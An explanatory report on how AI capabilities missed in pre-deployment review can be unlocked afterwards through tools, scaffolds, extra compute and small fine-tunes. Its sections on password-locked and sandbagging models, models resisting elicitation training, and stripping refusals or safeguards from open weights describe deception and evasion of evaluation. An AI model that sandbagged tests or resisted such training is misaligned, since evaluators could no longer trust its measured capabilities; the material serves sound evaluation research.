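# Evaluating AI systems whose capabilities can be unlocked after deployment review

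## What a deployment review tests, and how capabilities appear afterwards

In a deployment review, the developer, sometimes with a government institute, tests what an AI model can do before its release, judges whether any of its capabilities are dangerous, and then decides whether to release it, add safeguards or hold it back. Reviewers test the model in one configuration, with particular safeguards and tools and a fixed amount of computing time. After release, people run the same model in other configurations, some of which can do more than the one tested. Export officials and defence buyers face a similar problem with equipment that leaves the factory with a function switched off or with room to add one later.

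### The parts of an AI system

A system like ChatGPT is built around a neural network, a web of simple processing units. Each connection between two units has a strength, called its weight, and the model is stored as a very large file of these numbers. Training adjusts the weights whenever the network gets an example wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts helped to write, divides the work into stages. In pre-training, the developer feeds the network huge amounts of text and other data for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model for use, for instance by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones, and this is usually when a model learns to refuse certain requests. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller dataset, such as a collection of radiological images. It changes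 the weights, and people other than the developer can do it.

Running a model after training is called inference, and whoever runs the model can choose how much computing time to use. Evaluators usually measure this in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. A model allowed more tokens can reason for longer before it answers, check its work and start again. Most products also wrap the model in a scaffold, which is software that gives it memory, repeated attempts or tools. Tools let the model do more than write text to a user, such as open a web page or run a program and read the output.

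Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* and found no consistent boundary between a model and the product built around it, so they proposed one. They define an AI model as the trained parameters (the weights) together with the architecture that says how to compute with them. An AI system is one or more models plus an interface to the outside world and whatever connects the pieces. The operator's standing instructions and any database the model can consult are outside the model, but a small trained add-on produced by fine-tuning is part of it. Filters on inputs and outputs may fall on either side, depending on whether they contain trained parameters of their own. This ambiguity is awkward because one of the most common safeguards is a safeguard classifier, a separate AI system that detects certain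 requests or outputs and stops the main model from answering.

### Every test measures one arrangement

To test a hypothetical model on a single security task, reviewers paste the source code of a small program into a chat window and ask for an input that will crash it. The model reasons about the code and proposes an input, but the program doesn't crash, so the reviewers record a failure. A month after release, a user connects the same model to a tool that runs code. The model tries a similar input, sees from the output that the program didn't crash, changes a few characters and tries again. The program crashes on the ninth attempt. The model's weights haven't changed since the review. The reviewers' result was correct, but it only covered what the model could do in a chat window.

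Real models behave much like this one. *SWE-Test* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) set 60 tasks drawn from 16 real programs. Each task was to find an input that would make the program run one particular branch of its code, and each came in two forms. In one, the model had only the source code. In the other, it could also query a checker that reported how close its latest input had come. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter), passed 8.3% of the tasks without the checker and 35.0% with it. Across seven models in the same scaffold, the average rose from 19.3% to 36.4%. Results also depended on the scaffold. With the checker available both times, GLM-5.1 passed 23.3% of the tasks in Claude Code and 1.7%, a single task, in Terminus 2. Each model had one try per task, so a difference of a few points means little, but these gaps are far larger.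 The gain from the checker varied between models, and the strongest in the comparison, Qwen3.8-Max, rose only from 50.0% to 55.0%.

Models can also score higher with more attempts, even without a new tool. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, let six models resubmit their answers on five benchmarks covering software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. Scores rose on all five, by 6.4 to 17.3 percentage points. These figures are averaged over runs in which the models received feedback on whether an answer was right and runs in which they did not.

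Before a pre-deployment capability evaluation begins, evaluators choose the tasks, scoring method, model version, tools, scaffold and instructions. They also limit the resources the model can use. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, lists the usual limits as caps on steps, tokens, time or money, which keep tests affordable and comparable. Evaluators who use these caps assume that a larger budget would not change the result much. AISI considers that this assumption was broadly true of older models but has become less reliable, at least on security tasks, for models released since November 2025.

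How a test scores refusals is easy to overlook and can matter as much as the budget. *CWE-bench* (2026), a set of 250 security tasks, counts an attempt as a failure when a safety filter blocks the request. That is reasonable for comparing products, since a blocked request is no use to the customer. But it could badly mislead as a measure of danger, because a low score may mean that the model cannot do the work or only that a filter blocked it, and the filter can be removed. One way around this is to test two versions of the model, as Anthropic did when it assessed Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. On the task of mounting a harmful influence campaign, the fully trained model refused, while a "helpful-only" version, without the training to refuse, stayed well below the capability needed to run such a campaign on its own.

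Tests vary partly because evaluators have different purposes. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) recommends copying real conditions as closely as possible, including the tools, filters and memory that end users will have. That is surely right for deciding whether a customer-service agent is fit to handle refunds. But an evaluator who wants to know what a determined attacker could get out of the same model has to remove the filters and provide ample tools, memory and other resources.

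### Disabled, latent and added capability

A capability that appears after the review may already have been present during it, with or without the supplier's knowledge, or it may have come from somewhere else. The difference matters mainly because it determines who could have told the reviewers about the capability.

A disabled function is a capability that the supplier knows is present and has switched off. For example, Anthropic released one model as both Claude Fable 5, which has safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, and Claude Mythos 5, which has the relevant safeguards lifted for a few trusted partners. In the imaginary case, the developer would have seen the model crash the program in its own laboratory and then put a safeguard classifier in front of it. The supplier knows about the capability on the day of the review, but whether the reviewers do depends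 on what the supplier tells them or whether they can test with the classifier off.

Latent capability is already in the weights too, but ordinary use or testing does not bring it out, and even the developer may well not know about it. *LLM Capability Limits* (2026) notes that different ways of prompting, steering or fine-tuning a model can expose different fractions of what it can do. Elicitation is an evaluator's effort to bring out the most a model can do. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test shows and what later users obtain from the same model. *Frontier Lag* (2026) describes a common form of this gap, in which models that fail without tools or scaffolding often succeed once testers give them better conditions.

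Reviewers can look for latent capability by plotting a model's score against its computing budget. If the score is still rising at the largest budget tested, the result is a lower bound on what the model can do, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*. In AISI's security suite, models solved around 8% of the tasks only at budgets of ten million tokens or more. A rising curve is good evidence of undiscovered capability, but a flat curve is weaker evidence that there is none, because the score might rise again with a different scaffold.

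Added capability comes from outside the reviewed model, through new training data, tools or restricted information. In the security case, a user might give the model the software maker's private list of known faults. Testing during the review could not have found this capability, because the model did not have it yet. New training data can also add capability. Distillation trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites researchers who produced highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. A model that passed its review in January could therefore be trained in June on the outputs of a stronger model that did not exist until May.

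Reviewers can still try to guess what people will add. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's commitment to prepare the version it tests to account for "the tools and scaffolding in the current ecosystem" that an attacker might use. The assessors wanted more detail on how the developer does this. Because the commitment refers to the "current" ecosystem, it covers only tools that exist at the time of the test.

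Latent and added capability are separate ideas, but a single success will often involve both, as the imaginary model's late success did. The code-running tool was added from outside and gave the model information it lacked, which was whether an input had worked. But the tool did not find the fault. The skill of reading the output and choosing a better input was in the weights, and so was whatever the extra attempts drew on. Shi and colleagues' results show how much can depend on what is in the weights. In the same scaffold and with the same checker, Qwen3.7-Max passed 30.0% of the tasks and its successor passed 55.0%. The effect of a tool also varies between models, so an evaluator can't account for it by adding a fixed number of points to a score. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports a test in which two models had tools taken away on security tasks.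 One model suffered most from losing its command line, while the other did about as well without the command line as without the Python tool.

### Who controls the unlock

An unlock is any step after the review that makes a disabled function or a latent capability usable. Who can take that step depends heavily on how the developer releases the model.

Many models are hosted, meaning the weights stay on the company's servers and users send requests over the internet, through an app or from their own software. The host runs the safeguard classifier and decides whether to lift it, and for whom. It also limits computing time, can watch for suspicious use, and can send a correction to every user at once. If a review missed something, the host can still act once it finds out.

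This control has gaps. A customer who uses the model through an API can build a scaffold and attach tools without asking anyone, which is all the user in the imaginary case did. Users can also sometimes get past safeguards by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. Some hosts also sell fine-tuning as a service, in which the host keeps the weights and the customer chooses the data for further training. The host therefore has fairly firm control over whether a disabled function is turned on, as long as nobody steals the weights or gets past the safeguards, but it has less control over latent capabilities.

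Anyone who downloads an open-weight model controls its safeguards and can restore functions that the developer disabled. A safeguard classifier is a separate program, which the downloader can choose not to run. Refusals trained into the weights take more work to remove, but the *International AI Safety Report* describes several ways to do it, including fine-tuning that undoes the earlier safety training. The developer cannot see this happen or recall the weights. Websites that host the files can take them down, which deters casual users, but copies survive elsewhere, and the developer cannot make anyone install an improved version.

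AISI compared leading models on security tasks and found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months before them. For most of 2025, the lag was six to ten months. Even if a host guards a dangerous capability well, anyone may be able to download a model with a comparable one within a year.

### Platform and configuration

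The platform is the underlying item, here the model's weights, together with everything it could be made to do. A configuration is the platform as supplied to a given user, with its safeguards, tools, instructions, computing budget and access rules. (Shi and colleagues use "configuration" more narrowly, for a model paired with a scaffold.) One platform can have any number of configurations. The imaginary model failed in one of its two configurations and passed in the other.

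Tests measure particular configurations, so no test can directly measure the most a platform could do. An evaluator can only try many configurations, take the best result and argue about how much further the next one might go. It is also unclear what counts as part of the platform. "Everything it could be made to do" clearly includes what the weights do with the classifier off and a large computing budget. It is much less clear whether it should include what the weights would do after a stranger has trained them on data that does not yet exist. A broad enough reading would put almost any capability within reach of almost any model.

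Should a review approve a model's weights or a particular configuration? A configuration is easier to define, but also easier to change after the review. The reviewers of the hypothetical model could have approved the chat interface, where the model failed the task, or the weights, which someone else could use to pass it.

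## Fine-tuning: how a small change to the weights brings out a capability

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, unlike a new scaffold or a lifted filter, but the change can be tiny. Researchers at Meta and two universities raised a model's mathematics scores by adjusting thirteen numbers in a model that has more than seven billion. Thirteen numbers can hold very little mathematics, so most of the skill must have been in the model already. If fine-tuning often works like this, a reviewer who finds a skill missing also has to ask how easily someone else could bring it out.

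### What training adjusts

In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer supplies demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good answers. The training program computes how much probability the model gives to each token of the good answer, then adjusts the weights slightly to raise it. Reinforcement learning (RL), the other main way to fine-tune a model, needs no demonstrations. The model writes several answers to each prompt, a scoring program gives each one a reward, and training raises the probability of the answers that scored well.

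The trainer doesn't have to adjust every weight. A popular shortcut is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A model's weights sit in large grids of numbers, or matrices. LoRA leaves each matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two much thinner matrices, A and B, so the model runs with W + AB. Training adjusts only A and B. Even so, the smallest ordinary LoRA for a model with eight billion weights has about three million parameters (numbers that training can adjust), according to *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026).

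### Eliciting a skill and teaching one

Suppose a model reads Welsh well but answers every question in English. Training it on one example with a Welsh answer may be enough to make it answer in Welsh, because the example only has to show which of the model's existing behaviors the trainer wants. A model that has not been trained on any Welsh would learn very little from the same example, perhaps thirty words and a little grammar, and would need many thousands more examples.

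Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, turned this intuition into a measurement. Before training on each example, the trainer records the model's surprise at the right answer, in bits. (An answer to which the model gave a probability of one half costs one bit, and an answer it was sure of costs nothing.) After training, the trainer measures the finished model's average surprise on fresh examples. The excess description length, or EDL, adds up the differences:

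EDL = Σᵢ (ℓᵢ − L)

Here ℓᵢ is the surprise at example i just before the model trains on it, and L is the finished model's average surprise per example. A model that guesses at yes-or-no questions starts at one bit per question. If the first example shows it what the task is and it makes no mistakes afterwards, its EDL is one bit. If it improves steadily over 1,000 examples until it gets everything right, its EDL is about 500 bits.

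Both of these models start with the same score, which makes them hard for a reviewer to tell apart. Donoway and colleagues note that a latent capability may look exactly like an absent one when testers compare only what the models do. The difference appears only after training. EDL depends on the training method, so it describes a model together with a way of training it.

*Bits That Count* (2026) applied the measure to several families of models on tasks ranging from arithmetic to multi-step reasoning. Eliciting a skill took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level. In many cases, a few bits from a single example unlocked a large share of the model's best performance.

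It is hard to know what a commercial model had already learned before a given round of fine-tuning. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, avoided this problem by building models from scratch and controlling what they learned. In one experiment, they trained models on records of chess games but switched off the training signal whenever the player to move was in check, which happened on about 7% of boards. The models still read the replies to check, but training did not adjust the weights to predict them. The researchers later switched the signal back on and measured how much data the models needed to reach a set level of legal replies. From the best point of each run, the models needed less than 1% of the data that an untrained model of the same size needed, or 3.1% to 7.5% including the warm-up steps that restart the training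 process.

To test whether a partly trained network picks up any new rule quickly, Marosi and Antal also taught the models a scrambled rule, in which a fixed code replaced each correct reply with a different move. Untrained models learned the two rules at almost the same speed. The chess models needed 2.4 to 16 times as much data for the scrambled rule as for the real one, so their general chess training had prepared them for real chess in particular.

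Before the signal returned to the training data, one model put about half of its probability on moves that would have been legal if the king had not been in check. Among the legal replies, its top choice matched the move in the actual game 64% of the time, against 68% for a fully trained model, so it could already rank those replies about as well. The first million tokens of returned training, 0.9% of what an untrained model needed, moved a third of the probability away from these illegal moves and left the ranking of the legal ones unchanged.

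### The free-energy account

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, distinguish training that makes existing behaviour more likely from training that puts new behaviour within reach. They argue that supervised fine-tuning and RL can each do either, and that people should ask which one happened rather than rely on the common shorthand that supervised fine-tuning imitates and RL discovers.

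They borrow their mathematics from the physics of free energy. For a prompt x, let p₀(y|x) be the probability that the original model gives the answer y, and q(y|x) the probability after fine-tuning. Each answer has an energy E(x,y), which is low for answers that training favours. In RL the energy is the reward with a minus sign. Training looks for the q that makes this quantity as small as possible:

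F(q) = (average of E(x,y) under q) + β × KL(q ‖ p₀)

The KL term measures how far q has moved from the original model, and β sets how heavily training penalises the movement. The solution is:

q(y|x) = p₀(y|x) × exp(−E(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) only rescales the probabilities to add up to one. This kind of fine-tuning therefore multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that depends on the reward.

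Suppose a model writes a correct proof once in 1,000 tries, and training gives a reward of 1 to a correct proof and 0 to a wrong one. With β at 0.1, the formula multiplies the odds of a correct proof by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so the trained model succeeds about 96% of the time. Someone who had tried the original model only ten times would probably have seen no correct proofs, and would conclude that the model had learned to write them during training. If the original model had instead succeeded once in a billion tries, the formula would raise its success rate only to about one in 45,000, and it would leave a probability of exactly zero unchanged. In practice, training would achieve nothing even in the one-in-a-billion case, because the model would almost never write a correct proof for the scoring program to reward.

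Language models give nearly every string of tokens some tiny probability, so asking whether a model could possibly produce an answer is not much use. Li and Liu use the narrower idea of accessible support, the set of behaviours a model can practically produce within finite budgets for sampling, search and training. Elicitation changes the probabilities of behaviours already in this set, while creation adds new behaviours to it.

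Li and Liu describe four situations, from easiest to hardest. In the first, the model already does what the trainer wants most of the time, and training makes it dependable, as often happens with a required format. In the second, the model succeeds so rarely that successes appear only in repeated sampling, and training can then make them common. Li and Liu think people are especially likely to mistake this case for a new capability. In the third, the behaviour lies behind what they call a barrier, where a long piece of work depends on a run of unlikely intermediate steps. Completing it may take search, tools or rewards for partial progress. In the fourth, neither the model nor the demonstrations ever produce the behaviour, so training has nothing to strengthen until somebody adds new information.

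The obvious objection is that RL has found strategies in mathematics and programming that no human demonstrated. Li and Liu accept this but attribute those strategies to the search, tools or outside feedback that trainers combined with the rewards. That seems right to me, but it means nobody can classify a training run without knowing what it used besides rewards.

The paper also acknowledges that there is no single agreed way to measure accessible support, which depends on how many attempts someone can make. A skill can be outside it for a reviewer who can make 100 attempts but inside it for an attacker who can make a million.

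### How few parameters are enough

If fine-tuning often selects among things the model can already do, a very small change to the weights should sometimes be enough to bring out a capability. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), a NeurIPS paper, measured how much of the performance gap between pretrained models and their fully fine-tuned versions could be closed by training a small number of parameters. Training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to 50% of the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95%. The share of the gap closed fit an S-shaped logistic curve as the number of trained parameters increased. The pattern held across task formats, subject areas, model sizes and model families, including reasoning models, and when computing time was increased.

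These figures are upper bounds on the smallest number of parameters that would work, since choosing the parameters more carefully might require fewer than choosing them at random. The gains are also measured as shares of the gap between performance before and after full fine-tuning, so closing half of a five-point gap is a small gain, and there is no gap to close on tasks that full fine-tuning fails to teach.

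Morris and colleagues used RL to train even fewer parameters. Their method, TinyLoRA, adds fixed random matrices to the weights and trains only the numbers that set how much of each to add. Every layer can share these numbers, so the method can train as few as one parameter. With 13 trained parameters (26 bytes), Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7.6 billion parameters, reached 91% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The size of the gain is uncertain because the paper gives two starting scores, 76% in its text and 88.2% in its results table. The harder tests are more informative. The model's average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 trained parameters and to 53.2% with 196. Training all the model's parameters gave 55.2%.

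Twenty-six bytes is 208 bits, and the training could not have written more than that into the model, which is strong evidence of elicitation. Some of what the training elicited may have been memorized, since Morris and colleagues note that the Qwen models may have seen similar problems in pre-training. The result also depended on RL, because supervised fine-tuning with 13 parameters reached only 83% on GSM8K. Morris and colleagues suggest that demonstrations make a model absorb every detail, useful or not, while a reward carries less information, all of it about the task.

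The size of an update is a poor guide to its effect, but a small update can still take a large training run. For GSM8K, the researchers went through 7,500 problems three times with four attempts at each, or about 90,000 attempts, to find good values for the update's few numbers.

### Models with a password

Evaluators who fine-tune a model to look for hidden skills can test the method by deliberately hiding a skill and seeing whether fine-tuning finds it. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) did this in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by training models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password.

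For the programming task, the researchers used a capable seven-billion-parameter model and a much weaker one-billion-parameter model. They trained the capable model to give strong answers when it saw the password and to imitate the weak model's answers when it did not. The trained model appeared to be bad at programming to anyone without the password. The researchers then tried to recover the skill by fine-tuning the model without using the password. They repeated the experiment with mathematics, multiple-choice questions and explanations of faults in code.

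On tasks that required a long written answer, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains so little information. Training on one kind of problem also unlocked others, even some that the researchers had locked with a different password. RL also worked if the model could already make passable attempts. When the demonstrations were often wrong, or the model could not imitate them well, performance levelled off lower, no matter how many the researchers supplied. This is a concern for any skill in which the model is better than the people writing the demonstrations.

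Locked models also show that repeated sampling is a limited test for accessible support. A model that imitates a weak programmer might almost never produce its best work, however often a reviewer samples it, yet training on one demonstration can bring that work back. A reviewer who only samples would miss this case, but Li and Liu's definition can cover it because it includes a budget for training.

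In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues (2025) made the skill harder to find. They built ordinary password-locked models and others that combined the password lock with circuit-breaking, a form of training that disrupts the model's activations (the numbers that pass between layers of the network while it runs) when the password is missing. They tested both kinds on multiple-choice questions about weapons of mass destruction and on programming problems.

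Hofstätter and colleagues compared fine-tuning with prompting and activation steering. The prompting methods included giving the model solved examples and writing the first words of its answer. Steering changes the activations during a run but not the weights. On the multiple-choice questions, steering failed, but prompting recovered the skill from both kinds of model, though circuit-broken models were somewhat harder and responded best to a combination of methods. On the programming problems, only fine-tuning recovered the skill from circuit-broken models, and it worked even when the training aimed only to stop refusals. The researchers concluded that evaluators should fine-tune whenever they can.

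### A second look at steering

*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, August 2026) showed that the earlier conclusion about steering was too broad. Sandbagging means deliberately doing worse on a test than one could. Reference-grafting sets the model's activations to a particular value, whereas earlier steering added a fixed amount to them.

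The method begins with a few questions that the researchers run through the model in both its locked and unlocked states. The average difference between the two sets of activations gives a direction, v. The researchers then measure how far along v the unlocked model sits, which gives a target, t. When the locked model runs, they replace its activations h with

h − (h·v)v + tv

This replaces the model's position along v with the unlocked position at five layers, chosen by testing which ones bring the locked model's answers closest to the unlocked model's.

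The lock behaved like a threshold. In one small model, the value along the direction was −28 in the locked state and +68 in the unlocked state. As the researchers raised the value from −28, accuracy stayed low until roughly +31, then jumped. This explains why some simpler edits fail. Setting the value to zero, a common form of steering, leaves this model below the threshold.

| Locked model and task | Share of hidden performance that grafting recovered |
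|---|---|
| Eleven password-locked models, multiple choice | 94% to 101% |
| Three password-locked coding models, programming | 92% to 105% |
| One password-locked general model, programming | 39% |
| Circuit-broken model that Le and colleagues built | −11% |
| Circuit-broken model from Hofstätter and colleagues | 35%, counting only coherent text |

On the eleven multiple-choice models, fine-tuning recovered 90% to 103%, so the two methods were about equal. Grafting also worked on two of the password-locked models that Hofstätter and colleagues had released, recovering 99% and 94%, but it recovered only 44% on a third. The earlier conclusion about steering therefore looks wrong for multiple-choice questions and too strong for programming. It holds up better for circuit-broken models, but fine-tuning also failed on the version that Le and colleagues built, recovering at most 19%, so fine-tuning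 can't be assumed to work.

A more basic limitation of grafting is that it needs examples of the model in its unlocked state. When Le and colleagues tried to do without the password, they recovered only about 28% of the hidden performance. The examples can come from a different subject from the dangerous one, since a direction found with school science questions also unlocked hidden knowledge of hazardous biology. But they must come from a model with the same kind of lock. A direction taken from a model prompted to fail recovered almost nothing from a model locked by fine-tuning. An outside reviewer with an unfamiliar model may have no such examples. Fine-tuning instead needs good answers to the questions, which are easier to get because the reviewer can often write them.

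### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can fine-tune the model as an attacker would and test the result. OpenAI did this before it released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) criticised the usual practice of reporting how often an open-weight model refuses unsafe requests, because this tests only the version the developer releases.

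OpenAI researchers imagined an attacker with machine learning expertise, data on the dangerous subject and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. Acting as this attacker, they used reinforcement learning to reward the larger gpt-oss model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. They then trained it further in two areas. For biology, they collected specialist data and trained the model to use a web browser. For cybersecurity, they gave it a command line and 264 practice challenges from hacking competitions.

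Under OpenAI's safety policy, a model reaches the High threshold in biology if it can give novices meaningful help towards creating known biological threats. Wallace and colleagues compared their fine-tuned version of gpt-oss with OpenAI's o3, which the company had already judged to be below High, and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The comparison with o3 helps gauge how dangerous gpt-oss could become, and the others help gauge how much its release would add to what anyone could already download.

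Fine-tuning made a large difference in biology. On one set of long written questions, the released model scored zero because it refused them all, while the fine-tuned version scored above the experts' baseline of about 20%. It still fell short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It scored one point higher than o3 on one of the four biology tests and lower on the other three. In a separate set of tests with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

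In cybersecurity, fine-tuning achieved very little. Scores on professional-level challenges rose by less than the margin of error, and no version of gpt-oss beat o3 on any of the tests. In simulated networks that required a chain of steps, every model scored zero unless it had hints. Wallace and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning and having the model choose among several next steps, but neither raised scores by more than four points. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker working on a private copy of the software might be able to make that many attempts, but on a live system so many failures would probably attract attention.

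The results differed because the gains in biology came mostly from removing refusals and from the browser, whereas in the security tests gpt-oss had never refused and the browser rarely helped. Its failures in those tests were general, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up too early, and OpenAI had already trained it extensively on that sort of work. Better scaffolds might help with some of these faults where further training did not.

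According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either area. On most of the biology tests, some other open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues write that their results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

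The method is a clear improvement on counting refusals, but the result is still a lower bound. The training data was limited, the scaffolds were simple, and attackers in 2026 have tools that did not exist at the time. The comparison with other open-weight models is more cautious than it looks, since the researchers did not fine-tune those models and so probably underestimated them. But Wallace and colleagues point out a problem with such comparisons, which is that a series of releases could each add only a little and together carry open-weight models past the threshold.

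The treatment of withheld data is harder to judge. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's pre-training data and roughly halved some other biology data. An attacker could put such material back, which the researchers say they did not try. They doubted that it would bring quick gains, because gpt-oss did about as well in biology as a similar OpenAI model whose biology data had not been reduced. Marosi and Antal's results give some reason for concern. They removed most material on the programming language Rust from the training text of a seven-billion-parameter model, and the model later regained the skill with a small fraction of the data it would have needed from scratch. But Rust is very different from laboratory biology, and their experiment did not test whether a model could regain dangerous knowledge.

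None of this applies to other weights. A reviewer of a 2026 open-weight model such as GLM-5.2 or DeepSeek V4-Pro would want to know whether its developer had run a similar test, and with what data and budget, before relying much on its refusals.

### From artificial locks to real models

Most of the evidence that fine-tuning brings out hidden skills comes from models in which researchers hid the skills themselves. Greenblatt and colleagues explained in 2024 that they used such models because they knew of only a few natural cases in which testers had failed to bring out a skill that a model had. Naturally hidden skills might be easier or harder to find than deliberately hidden ones.

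Artificial locks are probably unusually easy to undo because a short round of fine-tuning put them there, and another short round can remove them. The locks also seem to control many skills at once. Greenblatt and colleagues found that unlocking one kind of problem unlocked others, and Le and colleagues found one direction that worked for both school science and hazardous biology.

Training a model on one skill may not bring out others that it lacks for ordinary reasons. In another experiment, Marosi and Antal took a model trained only on chess games without checks and trained it further on 3,072 replies to checks by a knight, which a player cannot block. The probability it gave to legal moves rose from 0.57 to 0.90 in new positions of that type, but fell from 0.39 to 0.35 in positions where the only legal reply was to block the check. The model improved at blocking only after training on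 blocks as well. If dangerous skills are like this, an evaluator who brings out one of them learns less about the rest than the password experiments suggest.

Le and colleagues tried a somewhat more natural kind of hiding, using RL to train a model to fail whenever the prompt suggested a test. Grafting recovered 95% to 101% of the performance when the model had to pick an answer. When they trained a model to fail in free-running text, grafting worked in only one of four usable runs. These models had no password but had still been trained to fail, and Le and colleagues leave open whether their method would work on a model that had come to hide a skill without such training. A model may also resist training meant to reveal its skills. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) showed this with models built to resist.

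Locked models are therefore more useful for ruling methods out than for approving them. If a method cannot recover a skill that researchers know is present, an evaluator should not rely on it to show that a skill is absent. Success on a locked model is weaker evidence that a method is reliable, because skills that were not deliberately locked may be harder to recover.

The chess models also suggest that the line between latent and added capability is less sharp than the password experiments make it look. They had never had the training signal for replies to check, so in one sense they lacked the skill. But they needed so little data to acquire it that most of the skill must have come from the rest of their training. Marosi and Antal found that the amount of data needed kept falling as models improved. They measured improvement by the log-odds of success that a model with the normal training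 signal would have reached by the same stage. Once those log-odds had passed the level the researchers were aiming for, each further unit cut the data needed about tenfold in chess and ordinary web text, and about fourfold in a notation for molecules. A developer that withholds the same data from each new generation of models may find that each generation takes less data to retrain than the last.

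## Tools, scaffolds and computing time: capability added without retraining

People can get more out of a model without changing its weights by connecting it to a tool, running it in a better scaffold, letting it try a task many times or giving it longer to work. An ordinary customer of a hosted model can do most of these things.

### How a tool or a scaffold helps

To use a tool, a language model writes a request in an agreed format, such as a line of code. Ordinary software runs the code and adds the output to the text the model reads next, so it can work from a correct sum or a current web page instead of a guess. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) describes an early case, Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that could call a calculator, a search engine and three other tools. It beat GPT-3, which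 had 175 billion parameters, on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates. Its developers had to fine-tune it to call the tools, but this took only about 0.1% of the computing used in its original training.

Scaffolds differ in how much they do at each step. In ReAct, one of the simplest, the model takes an action, sees the result and repeats. In Triframe, one copy of the model suggests a strategy, several copies propose actions and others compare the proposals. The scaffold then carries out only the highest-rated action.

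Checks like these matter most on long tasks, because errors compound. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes a ten-step task without a mistake only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). If the scaffold catches and repairs half of the mistakes, each step succeeds 95% of the time and the whole task succeeds 60% of the time.

### Repeated attempts and the need for a checker

Suppose that the imaginary model from the security review has a 5% chance of crashing the program each time it proposes an input. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

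1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

where p is the chance on each attempt. With p at 0.05, ten attempts give a 40% chance, 20 give 64% and 100 give 99.4%. A reviewer who allowed one attempt would probably have recorded a failure, while a user who allowed 100 would almost certainly succeed.

Real attempts are not independent, because they all come from the same weights. A model that misreads the source code once will probably misread it again. An average score can also hide large differences between tasks. A model that scores 5% on 100 tasks might have a 5% chance of solving each one, in which case 20 attempts at each would solve about 64. Or it might always solve five tasks and never solve the others, in which case 20 attempts at each would still solve five.

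Measured results usually fall between these extremes. *Cyber-Zero* (2025) tested a 14-billion-parameter model on puzzles from hacking competitions, where success means finding a hidden string of text. The model solved 7.7% of the puzzles with one attempt and 9.6% with two. If each attempt had an independent 7.7% chance of solving any given puzzle, two attempts would have solved 14.8%.

More attempts also help little if the user can't tell which one worked. In the security task this is easy, since the program either crashes or doesn't. But suppose the user can't run the program and relies on a second model to judge the inputs. This judge accepts every good input but also one bad input in ten. Out of 1,000 inputs, it will accept the 50 good ones and 95 of the 950 bad ones, so the first input it accepts has only a 34% chance of being good. Improving those odds would take a better judge rather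 than more attempts.

The resubmission tests by McFadyen and colleagues suggest how much a checker helps. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, resubmission added 25.2 percentage points with feedback on whether an answer was right and 9.3 without it. On a set of command-line tasks, feedback made no significant difference to eventual success, perhaps because the models could run their own work to see whether it functioned. The scores without feedback are still somewhat generous, because the researchers gave credit if any submission was correct. On medical questions, models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

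### Longer reasoning

Each token a model writes depends on the text before it, so a model that writes out its working can use an intermediate result later. A larger token budget also lets a model with tools take more actions, such as reading another file or testing another input. Very long runs fill the context window, the amount of text a model can read at once, so scaffolds compress the earlier text. In McFadyen and colleagues' tests, the model wrote a summary to replace its earlier turns whenever the text passed 130,000 tokens.

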